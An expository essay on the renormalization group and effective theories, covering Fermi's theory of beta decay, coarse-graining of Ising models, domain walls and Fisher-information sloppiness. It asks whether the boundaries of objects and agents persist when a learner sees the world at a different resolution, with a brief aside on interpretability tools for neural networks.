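# The renormalization group and effective theories: do the boundaries of objects and agents survive a change of resolution?

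## Scale, coarse-graining and effective theories

The renormalization group (RG) is a method for working out how the description of a system changes when it is viewed more coarsely. Physicists developed it for magnets, fluids and elementary particles, to find out which small-scale details still affect the behaviour of the whole. It also explains why effective theories succeed, which are theories that are accurate within a stated range of scales and leave out what happens below it. Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, gives the example of a bridge, which engineers can design from Newton's laws, the theory of elasticity and a few measured numbers such as the stiffness of steel, without the mass of the Higgs boson or a theory of quantum gravity.

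The same methods bear on whether a learner that sees the world at a far finer or coarser resolution than humans do would still sort it into people, animals and tables. A learner here is anything that builds a picture of the world from what it can register, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Humans sort their surroundings into these categories with eyes that can just separate two marks a tenth of a millimetre apart at reading distance.

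Resolution here means the smallest differences in space, time or state that an observer or learner can register. An observable is a quantity that a particular observer or learner can register, so the grain of a table top is an observable for a carpenter but not for a weather satellite. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, by averaging, grouping or discarding some of the original variables.

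An object boundary is a surface around parts that have tighter ties to each other than to the outside. When someone lifts one corner of a table, the other three corners move with it, while the floor and the air stay roughly where they were. An agent boundary is an object boundary that influence crosses mainly through sensing and acting. Most outside influences on a mouse's behaviour come in through its eyes, ears, nose and whiskers, and most of its effects on its surroundings go out through its muscles. The Markov blanket is a related but stricter concept from statistics. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The words "tighter" and "mainly" make the definitions of object and agent boundaries comparative, and the comparisons may give different results for a learner that registers different influences.

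### One step of the renormalization group

The usual setting is the Ising model, a grid of sites, each in one of two states. In a magnet, the states represent atomic moments pointing up or down; in a fluid, they represent small patches of high or low density. Neighbouring sites tend to agree, and heat disturbs the agreement. A coupling is a number in a theory that sets how strongly its parts influence one another or respond to an outside field. The simplest Ising model has two couplings. One sets the strength of the pull towards agreement between neighbours, relative to the temperature, and the other sets the response to an outside magnetic field. In a fluid, pressure takes the place of the magnetic field.

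The correlation length is the distance over which fluctuations in a system remain statistically linked. In a hot magnet it is a few atoms. As the magnet cools towards its critical temperature, below which it can stay magnetised with no outside field, the correlation length grows without limit. Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, described the corresponding critical point in water, at a pressure of 218 atmospheres, where the distinction between liquid and steam vanishes. Drops and bubbles of every size, from the visible down to the atomic, mix together, and the fluid scatters light and turns milky. An ordinary drop of water has an object boundary maintained largely by surface tension. At the critical point, the surface tension between liquid and steam falls to zero, so it no longer holds the drops and bubbles together.

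Following every site is hopeless in such a state. Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, divided the grid into cells, each much larger than an atom and much smaller than the correlation length, and took the total magnetization of each cell as a new variable. Kadanoff (2014), in *Innovations in Statistical Physics*, gave a version simple enough to do by hand. Boxes three sites wide and three high cover the grid, and each box is coloured red if most of its nine sites are red, and green otherwise. The picture is then shrunk by a factor of three, so that the boxes take the place of the sites. The last step is to find the values of the couplings at which an ordinary Ising model would produce pictures like the new one.

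"Like" has a statistical meaning here. The couplings determine how probable each pattern is, and the step is meant to preserve the probabilities of large patterns while discarding individual sites. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the method on neural networks and describes the same operation in general terms. The operation eliminates the variables finer than a chosen resolution, then re-expresses the remaining variables and their couplings so that the theory still predicts the correct large-scale measurements.

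The nine sites in a box have 512 possible patterns, and exactly half of them make the box red, so the box keeps one bit out of nine. Each fine picture gives only one coarse picture, but a coarse picture made of nine boxes is compatible with about 5 × 10²¹ different fine pictures, so recovering the original from it would require a guess.

What happens to a bounded object depends on its size. A red island 300 sites across in a green sea becomes about 100 boxes across, with a slightly simplified coastline. An island of two sites by two always disappears, because it can fill at most four of the nine sites in any box. An island of three sites by three survives if it coincides with a box. If it lies one site over and one site down from a box, it covers four, two, two and one sites of the four boxes it touches, and it vanishes from all of them. So for objects close to the limit of resolution, survival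 depends partly on where the observer laid the boxes.

The renormalization group (RG) is the method of coarse-graining step by step and tracking how the couplings change. The RG flow is the path the couplings take, and a fixed point is a set of couplings that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. The correlation length restricts where fixed points can lie. Each of Kadanoff's steps triples the box width but leaves the physical correlation length unchanged, so the correlation length measured in boxes is divided by three. At a fixed point this value must stay the same, so it can only be zero or infinite. It is zero at extreme temperatures, where fluctuations at different sites are independent, and infinite at the critical point.

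Kadanoff had the idea in one week around Christmas 1965. He assumed that near the critical point the box problem is the same as the site problem, but with new values for two numbers, the deviation *t* of the temperature from its critical value and the deviation *p* of the pressure. If a box is *l* times as wide as a site, *t* becomes *t* × *l*^*y* and *p* becomes *p* × *l*^*z*. The physical correlation length must be the same in both descriptions, and this alone implies that it grows as *t*^(−1/*y*) near the critical point. But Kadanoff could not calculate *y* or *z*, and by his own account nobody could complete the theory for the next six years.

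Kenneth Wilson came to the problem from particle physics. In 1954 Murray Gell-Mann and Francis Low had studied how the effective electric charge in quantum theory depends on the scale at which one measures it, and Wilson had since been trying to solve such theories one range of scales at a time. In the summer of 1966 he saw that his ideas should apply to critical points, but colleagues told him that Kadanoff had got there first. In 1971 he combined the two lines of work, using wavelengths instead of boxes. He averaged over the fluctuations in a thin band of wavelengths near atomic size, worked out how the couplings had changed, and repeated the process at successively longer wavelengths. He also gave up the assumption that the coarse problem has the same form as the fine one. Averaging can generate couplings that the original theory did not contain, and Wilson allowed that an exact description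 might need thousands of them. The method remains workable because most of these couplings fade as the steps continue.

### Which couplings grow and which fade

Near a fixed point, coarsening lengths by a factor *b* multiplies each coupling's distance from its fixed-point value by *b*^*y*, where the exponent *y* is specific to that coupling. Ten steps with *b* = 2 coarsen lengths 1,024-fold. A coupling with *y* = 1 ends up 1,024 times farther from its fixed-point value, and a coupling with *y* = −1 ends up 1,024 times closer. If the two distances started out equal, the first is now about a million times the second.

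Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under coarse-graining near a fixed point, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Temperature is the standard example of a relevant coupling. In the two-dimensional Ising model, which Lars Onsager solved exactly in 1944, the correlation length grows as 1/*t*, so *y* is exactly 1. If the temperature of such a magnet is one part in a million away from critical, then after ten doublings of the block size it is effectively one part in a thousand away. After twenty doublings, when each block is about a million sites wide, the magnet no longer resembles a critical one. The electric charge is marginal. The number that expresses its strength changes by about 8% over an enormous range of lengths, from 1/137 at everyday distances to about 1/127 at the energies of a large particle collider.

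Systems with different microscopic make-up can behave alike at large scales, which is called universality. For example, the exponent 1/*y* in the law *t*^(−1/*y*) is the same for many unlike materials. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) credits Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff with independently stating the general hypothesis in 1971. The renormalization group flow explains universality. Two materials start with different values of very many couplings, but the differences lie in irrelevant couplings, which shrink at every step. Once an experimenter has tuned the relevant couplings, for instance by setting the temperature to its critical value, both materials flow to the same fixed point, which determines the exponents.

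Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, stress how unusual this explanation is. Most scientific explanations account for one event or one law, but this one uses a flow defined on a whole space of theories to account for a feature that a large class of them share. They also argue that universality is what philosophers already knew as multiple realizability, the idea that one kind of thing can be made of many different kinds of stuff.

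Experiments show that fluids, magnets and alloys share critical exponents. Wilson presented a single fixed point governing them all as the hypothesis that explains this finding, and the measured and calculated exponents support it. An older theory by Lev Landau, which in effect averages only over atomic-scale fluctuations, gives 1/2 for the exponent of the correlation length, but measurements in three dimensions give a value near 2/3. Wilson's deliberately simplified calculation gives 0.6, and modern calculations for the Ising model give 0.63. Universality covers only exponents and a few related quantities, and the critical temperature still differs from material to material. A learner that could observe only large blocks and measure only exponents could not tell a fluid from a magnet with the matching symmetry, but it could if it also measured the critical temperature.

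### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In the Ising model, the physicist starts with the fine description and derives the coarse one. Often only the coarse description is available, and then it matters how much we can infer from it about the finer one. The standard example is beta decay, in which a neutron inside an atomic nucleus turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino (in today's terms, an antineutrino). Enrico Fermi developed a theory of it in 1933. Weingarten (2026) recounts in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding* that Fermi had the measured spread of electron energies, Wolfgang Pauli's recent proposal that neutrinos exist, and the quantum theory of electricity as a model. He treated the decay as a contact interaction, in which four particles meet at one point and a single number, now written G_F, sets how strongly they interact. *Bottoms Up* (2022) points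 out that Fermi's theory was an effective field theory, although nobody had that concept at the time.

The finer theory, part of the Standard Model of particle physics, replaces the contact with two events. The neutron emits a W boson, a heavy and very short-lived particle, and the W then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W's mass, M_W, is about 80.4 GeV. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a proton's mass is a little under one GeV. In particle physics, higher energy means finer resolution, and 80.4 GeV corresponds to a length of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few hundred times smaller than a proton.

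Manohar derives Fermi's theory from this one in a few lines. The exchange of a W contributes a factor 1/(p² − M_W²), where p is the momentum that the W carries. When p is small compared with M_W, that factor expands into a series:

1/(p² − M_W²) = −(1/M_W²) × (1 + p²/M_W² + p⁴/M_W⁴ + …)

The leading term does not contain p at all, and an interaction that does not depend on momentum is an interaction at a point. That is Fermi's contact. Comparing its strength in the two theories gives

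G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²)

where g is the strength with which the W couples to other particles. The W has now dropped out as a thing and left a number behind. *Effective Field Theory* gives the physical reason why nobody misses it at low energy: there is not enough energy around to produce one.

The neglected terms of the series give the error, which at energy E is of order (E/M_W)². At 1 MeV, a typical energy for nuclear beta decay, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It rises to about 25% at 40 GeV, and at 80 GeV the later terms are as large as the leading one, so the series is useless. Fermi's theory works so well in nuclear physics because there is a wide gap, here a factor of 80,000, between the scale of the fine detail and the scale of the behaviour being described. Such a gap is called a separation of scales.

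Someone who had only Fermi's theory could have worked out roughly where it would fail. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron that decays by the same force, has a lifetime of 2.197 microseconds, from which physicists calculate that G_F is about 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². Those units mean that 1/√G_F is an energy, about 300 GeV. The theory also predicts that neutrino collision rates grow with the square of the collision energy, so at high enough energies the probabilities would exceed one. The theory must therefore break down at some energy, and 300 GeV is the natural guess.

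The guess is almost four times too high. G_F depends only on the ratio of g to M_W, so a light W with a weak coupling and a heavy W with a strong one produce the same contact interaction. The estimate therefore gives only an order of magnitude. Separating g from M_W requires the next term of the series, which in muon decay is a correction of about one part in a million. Manohar notes that physicists inferred the scale through the Z boson, the W's neutral partner, by measuring how a small left-right asymmetry in electron scattering changes with energy. Neubert, in *Effective Field Theory and Heavy Quark Physics*, says that early low-energy measurements had indicated a mass scale of around 100 GeV and that this was instrumental in finding the right theory.

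Fermi's coupling is irrelevant in the technical sense. Its effective strength at energy E is G_F × E², which means *y* = −2, and ten doublings of length divide it by about a million. This is most of the reason the weak force is weak, since the coupling g of the W is about 0.65, roughly twice the electric charge in the same units. Neubert calls the vocabulary of relevant and irrelevant "one of the worst misnomers" in physics, because the irrelevant couplings are the ones that carry information about the finer theory. An irrelevant coupling can also be responsible for an entire effect. No force stronger than the weak force lets a neutron decay, so the decay is due entirely to a tiny coupling. Manohar gives a similar example from the hydrogen atom, where the weak force matters to the energy levels only at a precision of 10⁻¹³ electronvolts but is the leading cause of the atom's slight difference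 between left and right. How much fine detail a learner can ignore thus depends on the observable as well as on the scale.

At the energies where Fermi's theory fails, the interaction it places at a single point turns out to have internal structure, including a new particle, the W boson, that can't be built from Fermi's original four. The value of G_F indicated roughly the energy at which new physics would appear, but not what it would be. The finer theory keeps the electron and the neutrino as they were and describes the proton and neutron as bound states of quarks. Philosophers disagree about whether effective theories describe real things, but the size of the theory's errors is calculated the same way on either view.

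Only a certain kind of theory allows that arithmetic. Manohar contrasts effective theories with mere models, such as an old picture of quarks inside particles that gets the particles' properties right to within 25%. The picture is not the first term of any series, so nobody can improve it systematically or calculate where it stops working. The everyday concept of a table is closer to that picture than to Fermi's theory, because it has no ordered list of corrections. A learner would have to find by trial the scale at which the concept stops being useful.

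### Three learners

"A learner with a different resolution" covers three cases that are worth keeping apart, because the loss of information runs in one direction only.

A coarser learner has only the boxes and never had the sites. It cannot recover an individual site, but if its measurements are precise enough, it may be able to infer that there is finer structure and roughly how large it is. Manohar considers an observer who measures the electric potential of a cluster of charges from far away. If the charges lie a distance *a* apart and the observer is at distance *r*, successive details of the arrangement contribute in proportion to *a*/*r*, (*a*/*r*)² and so on. At a distance of a hundred times the size of the cluster, an observer who measures to one part in a thousand can fit four numbers, and one who measures to one part in a hundred thousand can fit nine. Either observer can estimate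 *a* from the sizes of these numbers. If the charges form two tight clumps, the distant observer sees a single source with some shape, and has to notice subtle patterns in the fitted numbers to learn how big each clump is. An observer who can measure in the gap between the clumps can learn this easily. A table is much harder to detect than the clumps for a coarse learner that registers averages over a square kilometre, because it leaves almost no trace in anything the learner can measure.

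A finer learner has the opposite problem. It has enough information to compute the coarse description, but need not do so. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. Wilson estimated that simulating the atmosphere with a grid point every millimetre would need about 10²⁵ points, far more than any conceivable computer could handle. So a finer learner with finite memory has to group its variables somehow to predict anything large. Whether it would group the atoms of a table together, and stop at the surface where people stop, is a substantive question. The irrelevance of most microscopic detail gives some reason to expect that it would, since any grouping that predicts well must keep the relevant variables. But the theory of the flow concerns couplings, which describe a whole material rather than a particular lump of it, such as a table.

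The remaining kind of learner works at many resolutions and can compare them. People with microscopes and satellites can do this, and so can some artificial systems, in a limited way. One example from Greenspan and colleagues is diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. When the noise is heavy, the network can recover only the overall composition. It fills in edges and textures as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale. Their other example is sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into separate features. When researchers allow an autoencoder more features, a coarse feature that responds to scientists in general can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as one box splits into nine sites.

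Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a trained network resolves structure in its data down to some effective resolution and treats anything finer as noise. They do not claim that neural networks obey the renormalization group in the strict sense. If the conjecture is right, a tool with too many features could keep splitting past the point where the network draws distinctions. The extra pieces would then come from the tool, just as what happened to the three-by-three island depended on where the boxes were placed. Greenspan and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to tell whether a decomposition follows the network's own scales or distorts or misses them.

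## A magnet and a diffusing cloud: which parameters survive averaging

The one-dimensional Ising model is a chain of spins that each point up or down. The coupling K between neighbouring spins can be calculated exactly from step to step with a pocket calculator. A large K means the chain is cold. Each link where neighbours agree multiplies the probability of a pattern by e^K, and each link where they disagree multiplies it by e^(−K). At K = 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

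### Removing every second spin

Instead of taking a majority vote in boxes, the calculation ignores every second spin, a procedure that physicists call decimation. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, set it out for students, following a 1975 paper by Michael Nauenberg. Take three spins in a row and add up the probabilities for the two possible states of the middle one. If the outer two agree, the middle spin agrees either with both or with neither, and the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which equals 2 cosh 2K. If the outer two disagree, the middle spin agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, and the sum is 2. The middle spin thus favours agreement between the outer two by a factor of cosh 2K. The remaining spins form a new chain, whose coupling K' favours agreement by a factor of e^(2K'). Setting the two factors equal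 gives

K' = ½ ln cosh 2K

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. Agreement between neighbouring visible spins falls from 88% to 79%, 67%, 56% and then 51%, at which point the chain is hard to tell from a row of coin tosses.

The same rule can be written more simply as tanh K' = (tanh K)². Here tanh K is the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. It is below 1 at any temperature above absolute zero, so repeated squaring takes it towards zero. The only fixed points are K = 0 and K = ∞, and the chain has no critical temperature above absolute zero. A colder chain only needs more steps to approach K = 0. When K is large, each step reduces it by about 0.35, so a chain that starts at K = 10 needs 26 steps to reach K = 1, and each remaining spin then represents 67 million of the original ones.

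Summing out a spin also leaves a constant factor, which the course text *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) works out as 2√(cosh 2K). This factor multiplies the probability of every remaining pattern equally, so it doesn't change what a learner sees, though it will matter for what a learner can infer.

Singh and Singh also treat a chain whose links alternate between two strengths, K₁ and K₂. In this chain, a coarser learner can detect microscopic structure that a finer one cannot. If a learner sees every second spin, one link of each kind lies between any two visible neighbours, so the chain looks uniform. If it sees every third spin, the hidden links are K₁, K₂, K₁ between one pair and K₂, K₁, K₂ between the next, so the alternation remains. With K₁ = 1.5 and K₂ = 0.5, the correlation between visible neighbours is 0.42 everywhere for the finer learner and alternates between 0.38 and 0.19 for the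 coarser one.

The chain also has edges of a sort, called domain walls, where one domain (a run of spins that point the same way) meets the next. At K = 1 the average domain is about eight spins long. After three steps it is just over two visible spins long, or 18 original sites. An average of nearly one original wall now lies between each pair of visible neighbours, so a run of agreeing visible spins often hides two or more walls. The coarse domains are therefore different from the original ones, not just less detailed versions of them.

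### Temperature and field in two dimensions

On a square grid, the same sum creates couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that neglecting these couplings after a single step leaves no usable critical point. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier used a different method in 1941 to locate the critical temperature exactly, at K = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.44.

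The chain behaves differently because a wall in it takes the same energy however long the domains on either side are. The number of places the wall could sit grows with the length of the chain, so heat always produces walls. On a grid, the energy of the wall around a domain is proportional to the wall's length, so wide domains of the wrong sign are very unlikely when the magnet is cold. In terms of flows, *Domain scaling and marginality breaking in the random field Ising model* describes the zero-temperature fixed point as unstable in one dimension or fewer and stable above that.

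The critical point of the two-dimensional model has two relevant parameters: the distance from the critical temperature, with *y* = 1, and the applied magnetic field, with *y* = 15/8. The field grows about 440,000-fold in ten doublings of the block size. Its exponent is 15/8 because the field acts on a block's net magnetization, which at the critical point is of order L^(15/8) for a block of width L. This is close to the L² of a fully aligned block, whereas independent spins would typically give a net magnetization of order L.

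Critical exponents are the powers that describe how measurable quantities vanish or diverge near a critical point, and the usual ones follow from these two values of *y*. In two dimensions, the magnetization vanishes as the 1/8 power of the distance from the critical temperature, because 2 − 15/8 = 1/8, and the response to a weak field diverges as the −7/4 power of that distance. In three dimensions, the values of *y* are about 1.59 and 2.48, so the magnetization exponent is (3 − 2.48)/1.59, or about 0.33. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same exponent.

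A real fluid has forces that act over several molecular diameters, forces among three molecules at once, and no exact symmetry between dense and thin patches. These features only shift the critical temperature and pressure or act as irrelevant couplings, which shrink with averaging. A few microscopic facts still matter after averaging, including the number of dimensions, whether the forces are short-ranged, and how many numbers are needed to describe the local order. A magnet whose spins can point in any direction needs three numbers instead of one and has different critical exponents.

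### What happens to the walls

Bray's *Theory of Phase Ordering Kinetics* describes how temperature flows under coarse-graining. Temperatures below the critical temperature flow to zero, and those above it flow to infinity. The walls between domains behave differently in the two cases.

Below the critical temperature, most spins within a domain point the same way. At 12% below, about 96% do. If the exceptions were scattered independently, a majority vote among nine spins would be wrong in only about two of every 100,000 boxes. The exceptions actually cluster into small islands, so errors are more common, but the islands have a typical size and further averaging steps remove them. These steps don't remove a wall between two large domains, because the boxes on either side of it have opposite majorities.

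*Invariance principle for a Potts interface along a wall* (Ioffe, Ott and colleagues, 2020) reviews proofs, beginning with Giovanni Gallavotti's in 1972, of how such a wall looks from a distance. In two dimensions, a wall n sites long wanders from a straight line by a distance of order √n, while its thickness stays bounded. A wall of 10,000 sites wanders by about 100 sites, or 1% of its length, and a wall of a million sites wanders by about 0.1%. The wall therefore looks straighter and thinner at coarser resolution. The paper extends this result to walls that run along the edge of the sample and to models with more than two states per site, at every temperature below the critical one. The surface tension, which is the extra free energy per unit length of wall, is positive at exactly these temperatures.

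A boundary that survives a change of resolution may not last. A magnet left alone below its critical temperature tends towards a single domain. Large domains form side by side when something holds opposite edges of the sample in opposite states, or when the magnet has cooled quickly. Bray shows a simulated grid that starts completely disordered and is then held at zero temperature. Domains form and grow, their typical width increasing as the square root of time, and later pictures look like enlargements of earlier ones. Surface tension pulls curved walls inwards, so a round domain shrinks at a speed inversely proportional to its radius, and one ten times as wide lasts a hundred times as long. The wall stays thin until the domain's radius is comparable to the wall's thickness.

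A domain also fits the definition of an object imperfectly, because neighbouring spins are coupled just as strongly across a domain wall as within a domain. The direction of the spins changes at the wall, so a learner that could detect the strength of the couplings but not the directions of the spins would find a uniform grid with no domains.

At the critical temperature, walls of every size are present and none of them looks smooth from a distance. *Convergence of Ising interfaces to Schramm's SLE curves* (2013) proves that, as the grid becomes finer, a wall running from one point on the edge of the sample to another approaches a random fractal curve of a known family. *The scaling limit of critical Ising interfaces is CLE(3)* (2016) does the same for the whole collection of closed loops around domains. Curves in this family have a parameter κ and a fractal dimension of 1 + κ/8, a formula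 that *Domain walls and Schramm-Loewner evolution in the random-field Ising model* (2010) checks numerically for a related magnet. For the critical Ising model, κ is 3, so the dimension is 11/8. When a learner looks at a region ten times as wide, a smooth wall is ten times as long, but a critical wall is about 24 times as long. Two learners with different resolutions would therefore measure different lengths for the same critical wall, and either could predict the difference.

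Above the critical temperature the surface tension is zero, and coarse-graining leads to independent blocks, as in the chain. Many small patches of agreeing spins still exist, but coarse-graining does not turn them into larger, cleaner ones.

A learner that sees only a few adjacent spins cannot tell which of these cases it is in. Neighbours agree about 85% of the time on a square grid at the critical temperature, and 88% of the time in the chain with K = 1, even though the chain's domains disappear under averaging. On a grid 1% above the critical temperature, the correlation length is nearly 60 sites, so the pattern looks critical in a window much smaller than that.

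### How much the data reveal about a parameter

So far the learner has known the couplings and asked what the coarse picture looks like. In practice, a learner has to estimate the couplings from what it sees. Fisher information measures how precisely the data can determine a parameter. It is large when a small change in the parameter makes the data noticeably different. An unbiased estimate has a typical error of at least one divided by the square root of the Fisher information.

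Each link in the chain is in effect a separate coin toss that decides whether two neighboring spins agree. At K = 1 each link carries 0.42 units of information about K, so a thousand links carry 420, and a learner that sees all the spins can estimate K to within about 0.05. Seeing only every second spin leaves 73% of the information, every fourth leaves 37%, and every eighth leaves 7.5%, which raises the error to about 0.18. The correlation length at K = 1 is 3.7 sites, and the information falls sharply once the visible spins are farther apart than that. A colder chain with K = 3 has a correlation length of about 200 sites. There, a learner that sees one spin in eight still has 97% of the information, because the visible spins show the domains nearly as well as the full set would.

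A model with several parameters has a Fisher information matrix, a table with a row and a column for each parameter. Its entries are

g_μν = Σ P(x) × (∂ ln P(x)/∂θ_μ) × (∂ ln P(x)/∂θ_ν)

where θ_μ and θ_ν are two of the parameters, P(x) is the probability of the data x, and the sum runs over all possible data. The matrix is necessary because parameters can compensate for one another. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, give the example of a mixture of radioactive substances when an experimenter measures only the total radiation. A slightly faster decay of one substance and a slightly slower decay of another leave the total almost unchanged. The data pin down some combinations of the decay rates well and tell the experimenter hardly anything about each rate separately.

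Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters that the data determine independently of the others, and its eigenvalue measures how much information the data give about that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy. If one eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another, measuring its combination to the same accuracy takes 10¹⁰ times as much data. A model is called sloppy if its eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten.

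### The diffusing cloud

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, used this matrix to study what can be learned about microscopic parameters from coarse data. Their simpler case is a cloud of particles on a line of sites. In each time step, a particle stays put or hops one, two or three sites left or right, and seven parameters give the rates of these seven moves. The particles all start at one site, and each parameter equals 1/7. The learner measures the density of particles at every site after some number of steps, with the same error at each site.

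After one step, the seven densities are the seven parameters, so the learner can measure each parameter equally well and all seven eigenvalues are equal. When the particles take more steps before the learner observes them, the eigenvalues separate into a hierarchy. The stiffest combination of parameters is the rate at which particles appear or vanish, which is zero only if the seven parameters add up to one. The next stiffest is the drift, or average movement per step, followed by the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the cloud spreads. The other four combinations affect finer features of the cloud's shape, such as its lopsidedness and the thickness of its tails.

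The supplement to the paper gives how fast the eigenvalues separate. At late times *t*, the information about the creation rate grows as *t*^(3/2) and the information about the drift as *t*^(1/2). The information about the diffusion constant falls as *t*^(−1/2), that about the lopsidedness as *t*^(−3/2), and so on. If the learner waits a hundred times as long before looking, it gets ten times as much information about the drift, a tenth as much about the diffusion constant, and a billionth as much about the last combination. Apart from constant factors, each combination is harder to measure than the one before it by the square of the ratio between the width of the cloud and the longest hop.

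This ordering matches the standard diffusion equation, which has three terms, for creation, drift and spreading. Drift dominates where it exists, as when a small particle sinks through honey, and spreading dominates when symmetry forbids drift. A fourth term never dominates, because particles that move at random cannot have a diffusion constant of zero. Machta and colleagues note that nobody could infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a diffusion measurement, and that knowing the angle would hardly help predict how particles spread in water.

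The parameters have no hierarchy of importance in data from a single time step. A learner that saw only single steps would have no more reason to record the drift than the rate of hops two sites to the left. Which parameters matter most therefore depends on how long the learner waits before looking, as well as on how the particles move.

Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) show in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, a later review with three of the same authors, that the effect also holds for large changes in the parameters. They compare two kinds of particle moving in a plane, one whose hops fill a square and one whose hops fill a triangle, with the sizes of the shapes chosen so that both kinds have no drift and the same diffusion constant. The two clouds are plainly different after one step, but after several steps both approach the same round, bell-shaped cloud. They also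 pick many sets of the seven hopping rates at random, keeping the number of particles fixed, and plot the predictions as points in three dimensions. The points fill a solid blob after one step and later collapse towards a sheet, on which the drift and diffusion constant are enough to specify a position.

The cloud's outline disappears along with the other details. In the seven-parameter model, no particle can move more than three sites per step, so after 100 steps the cloud has an outer limit 300 sites from the start. But about two thirds of the particles lie within 20 sites of the start, and the chance of finding a given particle at the limit is less than one in 10⁸⁴. A coarse learner would describe the cloud by its centre and width and find no edge. A finer learner would find no object boundary either, because nothing ties the particles to one another.

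### Hiding the sites of a magnet

Fluctuations average out at large scales in diffusion but not near a critical point, so Machta and colleagues repeated the exercise with a two-dimensional Ising model of 64 by 64 sites at its critical temperature. Its 13 parameters were an applied field and 12 couplings between pairs of nearby spins, with horizontal and vertical couplings allowed to differ. They hid half of the sites in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remainder, and so on. They then calculated how much the visible spins still revealed about the original 13 parameters, rather than working out new couplings for the visible sites as Kadanoff and Wilson did. For this calculation, they held the visible spins fixed and had a computer redraw the hidden ones many times.

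When every spin is visible, the field and the combination of couplings that shifts the critical temperature already stand out from the other 11 combinations, whose eigenvalues lie close together. Far above the critical temperature this distinction fades, and all the couplings are about equally easy to measure. Machta and colleagues add that at this level of detail the usual Ising model, with couplings only between nearest neighbours, is a poor description of a mixture of liquids and even of a magnet.

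As the sites disappear, the two large eigenvalues hardly change, while the others fall at steady rates. According to the supplement, the slowest-falling of these halve at each step, as expected when the number of spins halves. Others fall to an eighth or a thirty-second of their previous value at each step. These rates correspond to *y* = 0, −2 and −4. Quinn and colleagues reprint the results but give 0, −1 and −2. The original values are probably right, because they agree with a separate theoretical calculation cited in the supplement. The order of importance is the same in both versions.

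Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, derived the pattern analytically. Their main result is that coarse-graining preserves information about relevant parameters and reduces information about irrelevant ones. Relevant couplings grow because the same deviation is expressed in terms of larger and larger blocks, but information about them does not grow, since hiding data cannot add information. The lost information goes into the constant factor produced at each step, such as the chain's 2√(cosh 2K), which is not recorded in the remaining spins. Raju and colleagues assume that the flow equations are linear, and they say their confidence in the result for magnets rests partly on the earlier simulations.

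According to the 2013 supplement, however, information survives only if *y* is at least half the number of dimensions, which is a stronger condition than being relevant. Temperature in the two-dimensional Ising model has *y* = 1, which only just meets this condition. In a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can turn in any direction, *y* for temperature is about 1.41, a little less than 3/2. By the same formula, the information about temperature would fall by around 12% each time the distance between visible sites doubled. Information also stops being preserved once the visible sites are about a correlation length apart, as in the chain at K = 1.

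The 13 parameters describe the material but don't give the position of any wall, so the learner has to look at the visible spins to find one. After six rounds of hiding, 64 of the 4,096 spins would remain, eight sites apart. Well below the critical temperature, they would be enough to locate a wall between two large domains to within roughly eight sites. At the critical temperature, the learner could still estimate the field and the temperature about as well from these 64 spins as from the full grid, but would miss most of the loops around smaller domains because they would fit between the remaining spins. A learner who sees only the 64 spins can therefore agree with one who sees the full grid about the law that governs the magnet, but disagree about how many domains it contains.

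### Choice of observables and models without a gap in scale

All of these hierarchies depend on what the learner measures. Raju and colleagues also study diffusion, but their learner follows one particle and records its position only at every *n*th step. The information about the drift stays the same, because the start and end points determine it, whereas it grew when the learner measured the density. The information about the diffusion constant falls in proportion to 1/*n*, and the information about the lopsidedness in proportion to 1/*n*². The order of importance is the same as in the 2013 paper, but the rates differ. Machta and colleagues say that no hierarchy should appear if experimenters design their measurements to isolate one parameter at a time.

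The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing the unit of a single rate from hertz to kilohertz changes its row and column in the matrix by a factor of 1,000. With a suitable choice of parameters, any model can have equal eigenvalues. The seven hopping rates are equally learnable after one step, but other parameters used in their place might not be. The change from one resolution to another is more robust, because for a given small change in the model, the ratio of the information in the coarse data to that in the fine data is the same whatever the units.

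In both physical models the hierarchy comes from a separation of scales, between the hop and the width of the cloud or between the spacing of the grid and the spacing of the visible sites. Many models in other fields have no such separation, and nobody can coarsen them step by step in the same way, yet they are often sloppy. Transtrum and colleagues report the same spread of eigenvalues in 17 models from systems biology and in examples from other fields. Typically each combination is less important than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so there is no natural place to divide stiff from sloppy, whereas in the theory of critical points the sign of *y* separates relevant from irrelevant. A learner with such a model has to decide how much accuracy it wants and cut the list there.

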